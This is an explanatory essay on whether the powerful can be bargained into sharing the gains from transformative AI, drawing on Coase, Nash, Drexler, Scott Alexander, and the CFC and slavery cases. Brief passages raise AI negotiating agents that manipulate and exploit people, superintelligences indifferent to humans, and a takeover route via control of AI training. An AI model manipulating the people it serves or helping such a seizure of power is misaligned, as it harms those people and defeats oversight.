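# Bargaining with powerful actors over the gains from transformative technology

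## What does it mean to bargain with the powerful over a technology's gains?

Bargaining with the powerful over a technology's gains means offering those who control the technology, or who could block its benefits, terms they prefer to no deal. These powerful actors are people, companies or states that own key assets or can use force or law, so a change requires their consent or inaction. The tools for studying such deals come from welfare economics and game theory, and economists have applied them since the 1950s to trade between states, wage talks and polluting factories. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted these tools because they expect AI to create great wealth and to concentrate much of it, and the resulting power, in few hands.

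The technology in question is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and so change the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a strict definition that requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans. They also quote Holden Karnofsky's older, looser definition, which requires only a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and no such transition has happened yet.

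If machines take over the work, income will follow the ownership of capital, which is concentrated in few hands. Income from work is spread fairly widely because each person has only one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stock.

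The size of the gains is much less certain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, compares three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest one, AI makes output 1.6 percent higher than it would otherwise be. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32 percent higher and growing at 15 percent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If output without AI is set at 100, and labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, workers in the extreme scenario would receive 59.4 (45 percent of 132) instead of 60. As a group they would earn about the same as they would have without AI, and practically all the extra output would go to the owners of capital.

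### A buyout in numbers

Suppose a practice, such as a polluting process or a legal monopoly, earns its owner 10 a year and costs everyone else 50. The others could offer the owner a buyout, a payment for giving the practice up. The owner will refuse anything under 10, and the others will not pay more than 50, but any payment in between leaves both sides better off. If the payment is 30, each side gains 20, because the owner receives 30 instead of 10 and the others pay 30 instead of losing 50.

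A party's fallback is what it gets if no agreement is reached. In the example, the owner keeps 10 and the others go on losing 50. The surplus is what an agreement adds to the parties' combined total. Here it is 40 whatever the price, because the price only moves money from one side to the other. A change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off is a Pareto improvement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and a situation is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible.

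A buyout can reduce a practice without ending it. In an exercise from *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, a noisy robot factory keeps the nurses next door awake. Cutting production from 120 robots to 80 costs the factory $1,600 in profit and spares the nurses $4,000 worth of harm, leaving a surplus of $2,400 to share. The bargaining stops at 80 robots because each further cut would cost the factory more than it spared the nurses.

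Suppose technology now reduces what the owner earns from the harmful practice from 10 to 1, perhaps because a harmless substitute does the job almost as well. The lowest price the owner can accept falls to 1, and the surplus grows from 40 to 49. The price itself need not fall as far, because the owner still knows that the others would pay up to 50. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the price drops only from 30 to 25.5. Much of the optimism about bargaining in an age of abundance rests on the lower minimum and larger surplus, and it is easy to read too much into them.

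### The Coase theorem and its conditions

If deals like this benefit everyone, one might expect people to find them without government help. The classic source for this idea is *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which the economist Ronald Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where the third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay the farmer $3 to keep that steer. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, keeping the steer costs him $3, so he will keep it only if it is worth more than that to him.

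George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem, and economists have disputed its content ever since. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions in the literature, many of them inconsistent with one another. He set out one that he considers logically valid, in which rational people whose transactions cost nothing will use resources efficiently no matter who holds the rights at the start. The stronger claim that they will use resources in the same way whoever holds the rights needs further conditions. One is that lack of wealth does not stop people from expressing how much they value things. That condition is hard to meet when one side is very rich, because people on the other side may value clean water or a secure income enormously and have almost nothing to bid for it.

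Even where the theorem applies, the starting rights determine who pays. The practice in the earlier example earns its owner 10 and costs the others 50. If the owner has a right to it, the others must pay between 10 and 50 to stop it. If instead the others have a right to be free of it, the owner would have to pay them at least 50 for permission but would gain only 10, so the practice ends without any payment. Both outcomes are equally efficient, but the others are better off in the second by the full amount they would have paid in the first.

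For any of this to happen, the rights must be clear, bargaining must be cheap, and the parties must be able to enforce their contracts. CORE Econ illustrates the need for clear rights with the chemical company DuPont. From the early 1950s, DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon in West Virginia. PFOA polluted the local water and caused serious disease and death, but for many years only the company knew anything about its effects. DuPont had no established right to use PFOA and the residents had no established right to water without it, so neither side had a definite right to trade. The money came through the courts instead, when DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million in 2017 while denying wrongdoing.

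Bargaining is rarely cheap once many people are involved. Coase noted that a deal requires finding the other parties, telling them one's terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that people observe it. Each side also has reason to misstate its costs to get a better price. Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic", and thought government regulation might well do better in cases such as factory smoke, which affects many people at once. According to Medema, Coase used the costless bargain as a fiction to expose weaknesses in the economics of his day.

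Bargaining over automation can fail because firms cannot enforce a deal. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a market in which a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the entire saving in labour costs. The dismissed worker then spends less, but all the firms in the market share that loss. Every firm therefore automates more than would maximise the firms' joint profits. With the model's illustrative numbers and very many competitors, they automate at twice the jointly best rate. A pact to hold back would raise everyone's profits, but each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. Rivals cannot observe how much a firm has automated, and punishing it afterwards does not undo the investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that bargaining would fail even if negotiation cost nothing.

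One could object that Coase counted inspection as a transaction cost, so the theorem is still correct and its conditions are not met. There have been similar disputes over the theorem before, and this one makes little difference to the firms, which still fail to make a deal that all of them want.

Economists have since extended Coase's reasoning from neighbours to whole societies. Under the political Coase theorem, societies without obstacles to bargaining reach efficient policies no matter who holds power.

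### Who gets the surplus

Coase wrote that the price, within the range both sides can accept, depends on their shrewdness as bargainers. A decade earlier, in *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) had proposed a more definite answer for two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that they not settle for a deal if another would be better for both, that they gain equally if their positions are interchangeable, and that removing options they would not have chosen anyway not change the outcome. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions: the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from that party's fallback.

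When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values an extra unit of it about equally over the range in question, the rule simplifies to giving each side its fallback plus half of the surplus.

Suppose there is 100 to divide. Without an agreement, the owner of the technology would get 60 and everyone else together would get 10, so an agreement adds a surplus of 30. Splitting the surplus equally gives each side 15 more than its fallback, so the owner gets 75 and everyone else gets 25. The product of the gains is then 15 × 15 = 225, whereas a split of 80 to 20 would give 20 × 10 = 200.

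Suppose next that the technology lets the owner do nearly as well alone. The fallbacks are now 95 and 0, the surplus is 5, and the split is 97.5 to 2.5. This deal is as efficient as the earlier one, and both sides prefer it to no deal. But everyone else now gets 2.5 from a successful negotiation, when before they could have had 10 without negotiating. A deal can therefore be a Pareto improvement over the current fallbacks and still leave one side with less than its earlier fallback.

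If anything, Nash's rule favours the weaker side, because it assumes both sides bargain with equal skill. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* notes that a party that can dictate terms will take the entire surplus, and the result is still Pareto efficient. In its example, Angela grows grain and Bruno has power over her. Under forced labour, she keeps 15 of the 46 bushels she produces, or 33 percent. Once legislation has given her a strong fallback and the two have renegotiated, she keeps 32 bushels of the same 46-bushel harvest, or 70 percent.

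In his earlier paper, Nash also assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Powerful actors often can, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations involving threats. A party's leverage is what it can withhold or inflict, and so what makes others take its consent seriously. Coase noticed that the cattle-raiser might gain leverage by enlarging his herd before the talks begin, so that the farmer will pay more to have it reduced. He regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the final size of the herd unchanged, but the farmer still pays the larger sum.

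### Other ways to the same end

In bargaining, the powerful actor consents to a deal because it is better than what they would get without one. Redistribution taxes part of the gains and gives it to others, whether or not the taxpayers agree. Regulation forbids, limits or puts a charge on a harmful practice. For example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task because it doesn't require an agreement among firms. Institutional checks, such as courts, elections and the separation of powers, limit what any actor can do to others.

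A Pareto improvement can come from a tax, without a bargain. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it and lowers the wages of those it can replace. Because total output grows, taxing the winners to compensate the losers can leave every kind of worker better off than before. Bargaining and legislation can also work together, since legislation gave Angela something to bargain with.

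### The hopeful argument

In an essay from early 2026, written with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann makes a fairly full case for relying on bargaining (*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*). She argues that many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it is too hard to learn the facts, work out what one wants, negotiate, and check that others keep their word. AI could make all four easier, for instance by giving each person an advocate that negotiates for them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe the limiting case, in which AI agents push transaction costs towards zero. Shahidi and colleagues, who named this the "Coasean Singularity", also see a risk that such agents will manipulate and exploit people. The other half of the case for bargaining is abundance. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian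 Goal Alignment* (2024) that the prospect of far greater resources can weaken the incentives for greed and conflict.

Ammann concedes that Coase's theorem does not guarantee a fair division of the gains, but argues that fast growth may make unequal shares tolerable. If Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1, and both double their resources every year, then each year Bob has what Alice had the year before. This depends on Bob owning something that grows. If he starts with only his labour, and it loses its value, doubling does not help him. Ammann also says her scheme would fail if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others.

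The hopeful argument is that the wealthy and powerful can be brought to stop harmful behaviour and share the gains from AI, because they will no longer benefit from the harm and will lose little by sharing. The argument depends on five assumptions.

1. The gains are so large that sharing them costs the powerful little.
2. The harm is a means to something else, such as profit or security, and not an end in itself. An owner who enjoys dominating others will not sell more cheaply because a harmless substitute has appeared.
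3. The parties can agree on a price, and somebody can pay it.
4. Both sides will keep their promises, including after the balance of power between them has shifted.
5. The weaker side has something to offer or to withhold. Without that, the owner's fallback approaches the full 100 and there is hardly any surplus left to divide.

The sections that follow test each of these in turn, beginning with the claim that great wealth makes sharing cheap.

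## Would much greater wealth make the powerful willing to share?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued for years that great abundance would weaken the motive to fight over shares. Drexler (2018) made the case in a talk at an effective altruism conference and returned to it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He calls an outcome Paretotopian if almost everyone is much better off than today and almost no one is worse off. The argument should apply even to actors who care only about what they own.

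### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Drexler begins with two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed total of 1. Whatever A gains, B loses, so neither has a reason to cooperate over the division. Suppose they hold 0.5 each.

If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain, since an even split gives each 0.75. But A still has good reason to be greedy. A could take all the growth and end up with 1 while B stayed at 0.5. A could also take 90 percent of the total, or 1.35, and leave B with 0.15, less than a third of what B had before.

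If the total grows a thousandfold, to 1,000, and A takes the same 90 percent share, B gets 100, which is 200 times B's starting wealth. B would now much rather see A take 90 percent of the total than all the growth, the reverse of B's preference at the smaller scale.

Drexler then accounts for diminishing returns by measuring the value of wealth as its logarithm. Every doubling is therefore worth the same, whether it takes someone from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, an even split of the thousandfold total gives A about ten doublings. Taking 90 percent would add less than one more doubling, and taking everything would add exactly one.

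The last step in the argument is to account for the risk of conflict. An actor who tries to take nearly everything gives the others a reason to resist, and the fight could destroy what they all hoped to gain. Drexler concludes that, given this risk, A does best to aim for a division the others will see as reasonably fair.

### How much risk is a grab worth?

Drexler does not say how large the risk must be to deter A from trying to seize a larger share, but his model gives a figure if we assume what happens when the attempt fails. Let utility, the measure of how much an actor values an outcome, be the natural logarithm of the ratio of wealth to starting wealth, so A starts with a utility of 0. A can accept an even split of the enlarged total or try to seize 90 percent of it. If the attempt fails, the growth is lost and A returns to its starting wealth of 0.5.

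When the total grows by half, the even split gives A 1.5 times its starting wealth, and ln 1.5 is 0.41. A successful grab gives A 2.7 times its starting wealth, and ln 2.7 is 0.99. If the chance of failure is p, the grab is worth (1 − p) × 0.99 on average. That exceeds 0.41 if p is below 59 percent, so A should try even if failure is somewhat more likely than success.

When the total grows a thousandfold, the even split is worth ln 1,000, or 6.91, and a successful grab is worth ln 1,800, or 7.50. The grab is then better than the split only if its chance of failure is below about 8 percent.

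A still gains by taking 90 percent instead of 50. This multiplies A's wealth by 1.8, which adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, to A's utility at every scale. But the amount A stands to lose by trying changes with scale. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still worthwhile, both for A and for an actor with linear utility, who values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last.

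| Growth of the total | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 100-fold | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

If A's utility is linear, the figure never drops below 44 percent, however large the total becomes. Growth alone therefore restrains A only slightly. Most of the restraint comes from the assumption that A values each additional unit less than the last.

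With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold gain, A must be at least 92 percent sure of winning before it tries. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that nobody in a race for advanced AI can justifiably be confident of victory, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end. That seems right for rivals of similar strength, but an actor who already has a decisive strategic advantage might well be 92 percent sure.

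A's choice also depends heavily on how much A would lose if the grab failed. In the calculation above, a failed grab wipes out the growth. Suppose instead that the growth happens anyway and the loser ends up with the 10 percent share. The grab is then worth attempting whenever the chance of failure is below 27 percent, whether growth is 1.5-fold or thousandfold. Abundance gives A a reason to hold back only to the extent that fighting puts the abundance at risk. A war between nuclear powers would do that, but a quiet takeover of a company's board or a change to the tax code probably would not.

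The even split may not be available either. If A expects B to seize 90 percent whenever A holds back, restraint leaves A with 10 percent. At thousandfold growth, A should then accept up to a 29 percent chance of failure, compared with 8 percent when it trusts B. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds, in a model of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), that once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

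In a footnote, Drexler points out a weakness of logarithmic utility. It implies that for someone with $100,000 a year to spend, moving up to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. Most people would care far more about the first increase. If so, the logarithm overstates the appeal of greed at large scales, and real people should be even more willing to share than the table suggests.

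But this holds only if they judge the whole change against their current wealth. Drexler says the argument requires a single decision about a very large expansion, not a series of small decisions. A thousandfold increase is roughly 17 successive increases of 50 percent. An actor who considers only the next increase, and measures it against its wealth at that point, faces the 59 percent figure every time instead of the 8 percent figure.

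Most forecasts describe growth in small steps. With the 32 percent gain in the extreme 2030 scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the grab is worth attempting even if its chance of failure is as high as 68 percent. If output then kept growing at the scenario's 15 percent a year, it would rise by half in three years but take about 49 years to rise a thousandfold. Someone deciding in 2030 whether to share would need to care a lot about the 2070s for Drexler's reasoning to apply in full.

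### Charity from a very large fortune

Drexler's actors hold back because others can resist them. Most people could do little to resist the owner of a fully automated economy. For them, a different argument applies, which Scott Alexander made on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, around New Year 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that anyone not yet rich when AI replaces human labour will belong to a "permanent underclass". He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything. Even if they do, he argues, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

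The joke annoyed many readers, and Alexander restated the point with numbers in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1 percent of it will equal today's entire economy, so redistributing 1 percent would be enough to keep people as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, as it might if people colonise the solar system, 0.0001 percent would be enough. He estimates that Americans currently redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

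The hopeful argument first assumes that much greater wealth would make the powerful willing to share. An owner with logarithmic utility who gives away 1 percent of a fortune loses about 0.01 units of utility, whether the fortune is a million dollars or a galaxy. Growing richer therefore doesn't make it easier to part with a given share, but it does make it easier to pay for a given standard of living, because that takes a smaller share of the fortune. Alexander's argument supports expecting the owners to keep everyone at or above today's level of comfort, but it gives no reason to expect them to hand over half of the gains.

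*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the world's billionaires' wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, that would yield $800 billion a year. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that more wealth will not greatly raise the proportion people give, since billionaires can already buy nearly anything they want for themselves. Six percent is already more than the small share Alexander needs, but donors choose their causes, and the figure does not show that they would fund an income for everyone.

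*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why being able to afford to share is a poor guide to whether someone will. It responds to people who expect superintelligent machines to spare the Earth because the sunlight that falls on it is such a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could send you $77 but won't, and Yudkowsky's point is that this depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants and very little on how much he has. The argument applies more strongly to machines with no interest in people than to human billionaires, many of whom do give. But in both cases sharing depends on what the owners want, and we can't learn that from a forecast of economic growth.

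Alexander also assumes that the owners will still be bound by something like today's property law. *On owning galaxies*, an essay written partly in response to him, argues that property always rests on force, and that whoever controls a vastly superior AI could ignore other people's property rights as the Spanish ignored those of the Aztecs. Alexander replied in the comments that the head of an AI company would have to be extraordinarily megalomaniac to attempt a coup that might well end in prison when he could become a trillionaire without one. Another commenter answered that being a trillionaire "is nothing compared to being King of the Lightcone", meaning ruler of the whole reachable universe.

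The two disagree about how much more the whole is worth than a generous part and how likely the attempt is to fail, the same quantities as in the calculation above. Alexander makes a good case that the chance of failure is high. The conspirator would have to replace the staff who train the AI, keep the change secret for months, and stay ahead of every other company and government. But most of these obstacles are other people who can refuse. Wealth adds to their effect by giving the conspirator a comfortable alternative, but it would do little without them.

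Alexander concedes that workers in the first industries AI takes over may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and he advises saving for that period. He also considers rule by a tiny number of people a serious danger to democracy and freedom, though not one that would leave his readers poor.

### Wants that more wealth does not satisfy

Positional goods stay scarce however productive the economy becomes, because their value depends on having more, or standing higher, than someone else. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which even an extremely productive civilisation could not let everyone do.

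Drexler's result does not hold for an actor who cares only about rank. The even split leaves A and B equal, and so does a failed grab that returns both to 0.5. A therefore loses nothing by trying, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold.

Few people care only about rank, and there are many kinds of status. Alexander points out that Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton all have high status of different kinds, and he doubts that anyone should be much troubled if a neighbour's moon is 20 percent bigger than their own. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that the rich of the far future might compete for old artefacts or land on Earth, which he considers a fairly harmless form of inequality. That is plausible for collectors, but harder to believe of two governments that each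 want to be the leading military power.

Other wants have no upper limit. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that are easily filled and spend what is left on the unlimited ones. Forethought notes that this could favour altruism, since there is nearly always somebody else to help. It could equally favour the desire for thousands more years of bliss, more and more shrines to oneself, or a larger galactic art collection than a rival's.

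A desire of this kind can be too weak to notice when resources are scarce and still affect A's decision when they are abundant. Suppose that A's utility is the logarithm as before, plus a small term proportional to wealth. At the starting point, this term matters only a hundredth as much to A as the logarithm does. With 1.5-fold growth, it makes no visible difference, and A would still accept up to a 59 percent chance that the grab fails. With thousandfold growth, A would accept up to 34 percent, compared with 8 percent without the added term, because by then A has all the ordinary comforts it wants and the limitless aim accounts for most of what it would gain.

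Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. But between 8 and 39 percent, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get, and these people tended to place more value on power and success. If wanting power helps people acquire it, this group will be overrepresented among the powerful. Everyone else may also be more ambitious than their answers suggest, since nobody has actually offered them the universe, as Yudkowsky remarks of friends who seem content with little.

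An unselfish goal can also be limitless. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Musk justifies his companies as the way to save humanity, which he thinks may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Such a mission can absorb any amount of money, and someone who sincerely believes in it may be less willing to share control than a person who just wants a comfortable life, because every dollar given up seems to set back the mission.

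People with limitless aims can still make deals if they want different things. One group might take the Milky Way and another the more distant galaxies. Forethought thinks such deals are especially unlikely to achieve much when each side has its own very particular use for every extra resource. For instance, no single form of worship would satisfy two groups devoted to different gods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a more hopeful case, in which people would each spend everything on simulated copies of themselves, but all value a good called "consensium" a thousandth as much. If they agree to pool their resources, each gets a million times as much consensium as they would have had copies, and so ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards. This requires a good that everybody values at least a little, and enough trust for everybody to contribute.

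An owner rich enough to house a million people in comfort for a negligible share of their fortune can keep a million people in misery just as cheaply, and some owners may want to.

Drexler argues that great abundance can make everyone richer while leaving their relative positions unchanged. In his example, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft. This could satisfy people who already have high rank and want to keep it, because the deal does not ask them to give any up. It does not help with rivals who both want the top position, or with people who want power over others, a problem Drexler acknowledges "remains problematic".

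His remedy is defensive technology that would keep the weak safe from the strong despite unequal resources. He argues that such security is achievable but leaves the details to other work, and in his later *Framework* he says that abundance addresses motives but not security. Alexander imagines a gentler safeguard, in which plutocrats rule separate colony worlds as god-kings and compete for subjects by offering them better conditions. This protects the subjects only as long as they can leave. In both cases, something other than wealth has to provide the protection. A ruler who values domination would also see the subjects' safety as a loss and want compensation for it.

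Here diminishing returns work against the hopeful argument. Suppose that A values its power over B at 0.1 units on the logarithmic scale. To give it up, A would need about 10.5 percent more wealth, since ln 1.105 is roughly 0.1. That is about 0.05 when A owns 0.5, but about 53 when A owns 500, or 53 times everything that A and B together owned at the start. The richer A becomes, the less it values each extra unit of wealth, so the more it takes to buy out its power. B can afford this if it has shared in the growth, but falls far short if it still has only 0.5.

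## Do the powerful stop doing harm when it stops paying?

The second assumption behind the hopeful argument is that harm is a means to something else, usually money, so people will give it up when it no longer earns them any. A simple rule helps to show when that is likely. An actor continues a harmful practice as long as

M + N > P + B

Here M, N, P and B are all sums of money. M is what the practice earns, and N is the least the actor would accept to give up its other benefits, such as status, control over others, security or the satisfaction of serving an ideology. P is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 50 counts as 5. B is any buyout on offer.

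M is how much more the practice earns than the best harmless alternative. A factory that makes 30 with a dirty process and could make 20 with a clean one has an M of 10. If the clean process improves enough to earn 29, M falls to 1, even though the dirty process still earns 30.

Suppose the factory's owner cares only about money, so N is 0, and expects a penalty of 2. The owner carries on while M is 10, but once M falls to 1, the penalty exceeds it and the owner stops without being paid to.

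A landowner who uses forced labour might also value mastery over other people at 15 (N = 15). If machines reduce M from 10 to 1 and the expected penalty is again 2, the practice is still worth 16 before the penalty, so the landowner will want at least 14 to give it up. Even if forced labour cost 5 a year more than machines, M + N would be 10, which is more than the penalty, and the landowner would continue at a financial loss. Once M is zero, and if nobody offers a payment, the practice ends only if N is no larger than the expected penalty.

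N is hard to measure while a practice pays, because the money alone would explain why it continues. Inferring N from the behaviour itself would let the rule explain anything, so a useful estimate has to come from other evidence, such as what the actor has given up in the past to keep the same kind of status or control.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A large company with many products probably values each one mainly for the money it makes, so the rule should work well for DuPont and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger, but campaigned against restrictions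 in the meantime.

In 1976, DuPont identified the chemical that became the leading alternative to CFCs, and in 1980 it patented a way to make it, according to an article on Dialogue Earth. But manufacturers dropped their research around 1981. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) reports that they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation. Even a harmless alternative doesn't lower M if customers won't buy it.

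DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986, it called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years given the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still refusing to end production. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). Its CFC sales were then worth $600 million a year.

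DuPont said it had changed its mind because a new report found ozone losses of up to 3 percent over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give more weight to profit. Ordinary CFCs had earned DuPont little since the late 1970s, when the American ban on their use in aerosols left the industry with too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, with fewer firms able to make them. The report on ozone losses also made stricter regulation more likely, so we can't tell from the timing of the 1988 announcement whether DuPont was responding to the danger or to the prospect of regulation.

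The expected profit depended on the law. As long as anyone could sell cheap CFCs, few customers would pay for a substitute, and a producer that switched alone would lose customers to its rivals. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms that would all prefer to automate less face a similar problem. The treaty solved the chemical companies' problem by limiting every major producer at once, and it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont had a particular reason to want European firms included, because US producers had lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result of the American aerosol ban while the Europeans kept selling.

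According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont would have liked 20 or 30 years for the transition, but it also supported the treaty partly because it feared a faster phase-out under American law. Smith (1998) describes how the company then lobbied for a quick, binding agreement and for stricter limits later. DuPont did not get all the profits it had hoped for from the treaty. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without DuPont's chemicals.

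### Were the substitutes ready before the treaty?

If companies already had good substitutes in 1987, they may have been about to switch even without the treaty. To test this, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She compared them with counts for hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but don't affect ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 percent. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history more closely, gave increases of 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

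Patents on substitutes rose gradually over several years after the treaty was signed. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if companies had developed the substitutes in secret and waited to patent them until the treaty made them valuable. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, learn to produce them cheaply and adapt the equipment that would use them. The early discovery of the molecules helps to explain why many people believe the substitutes were ready.

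Researchers also dispute whether the treaty required countries to do more than they would have done voluntarily. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that its first targets did not, because countries with higher national incomes had made larger emission cuts before the treaty. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that the emissions data they used were largely estimates and overstated the cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had relied on the same data. Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their argument covers only the first targets. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete ban, and Dugoua's explanation is that the modest early limits led companies to do the research that made the ban affordable.

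The Protocol has since ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Yet some producers still found it worthwhile to break the ban. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly between 2014 and 2017, and Science News reported that researchers traced about half of the illegal pollution to eastern China. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, the Chinese government responded with inspections that found 16 companies using CFC-11 illegally, and it installed equipment to monitor producers of a related chemical in real time. By 2019, global CFC-11 emissions had returned to their 2008–2012 level.

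The ozone case fits the rule, but governments made the substitutes profitable by restricting the harmful product. When some firms went back to that product, governments had to raise the expected penalty again.

### Was British slavery failing when Britain ended it?

British ships carried 832,047 enslaved Africans between 1751 and 1775, 43 percent of the total for those years, according to figures cited by Daunton (2023). Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in the Caribbean colonies from 1834. If slavery had become unprofitable by then, abolition would be a very large example of powerful people ending a harm because it no longer paid.

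Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made that case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), writing that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition". He argued that the sugar colonies had been in decline since the American War of Independence cut off their food supplies. In Jamaica alone, 15,000 enslaved people died of famine between 1780 and 1787. The planters had exhausted soil and large debts, and they produced too much sugar for the protected British market they relied on. Bringing in more captives to plant more cane would only have added to the surplus.

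Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. A review essay in The New York Review of Books explains that he relied on trade statistics, as Williams often had. The value of trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade reached new peaks in the early 1800s and began its long decline only well after 1807. Most historians came to accept Drescher's view.

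In *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001), Ryden reopened the question by looking at what planters were paid for their sugar. Earlier historians had used London prices, which rose in wartime because shipping became more expensive and the currency lost value. Ryden took prices from Jamaican plantation records and corrected them for inflation. Between 1795 and 1807, the real price fell by more than 40 percent, too steeply for lower production costs to explain.

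These findings conflict less than the debate suggests. After a 40 percent fall in price, a planter has to sell two-thirds more sugar to earn the same revenue. Exports could therefore reach a record while many planters were in serious trouble. Ryden's evidence makes Williams's account of 1807 more plausible, though it doesn't show that low prices led Parliament to act.

It also leaves open whether slavery was less profitable than the alternative. Low sugar prices would hurt a planter who employed free workers too, and M depends on the difference in profit between slave and free labour. After emancipation, planters found that free workers would not accept the conditions that had made sugar so profitable, and Britain brought in indentured labourers from Africa and Asia to keep the plantations going. Although the enslaved population of the British colonies had been shrinking since the slave trade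 ended, those colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until 1834.

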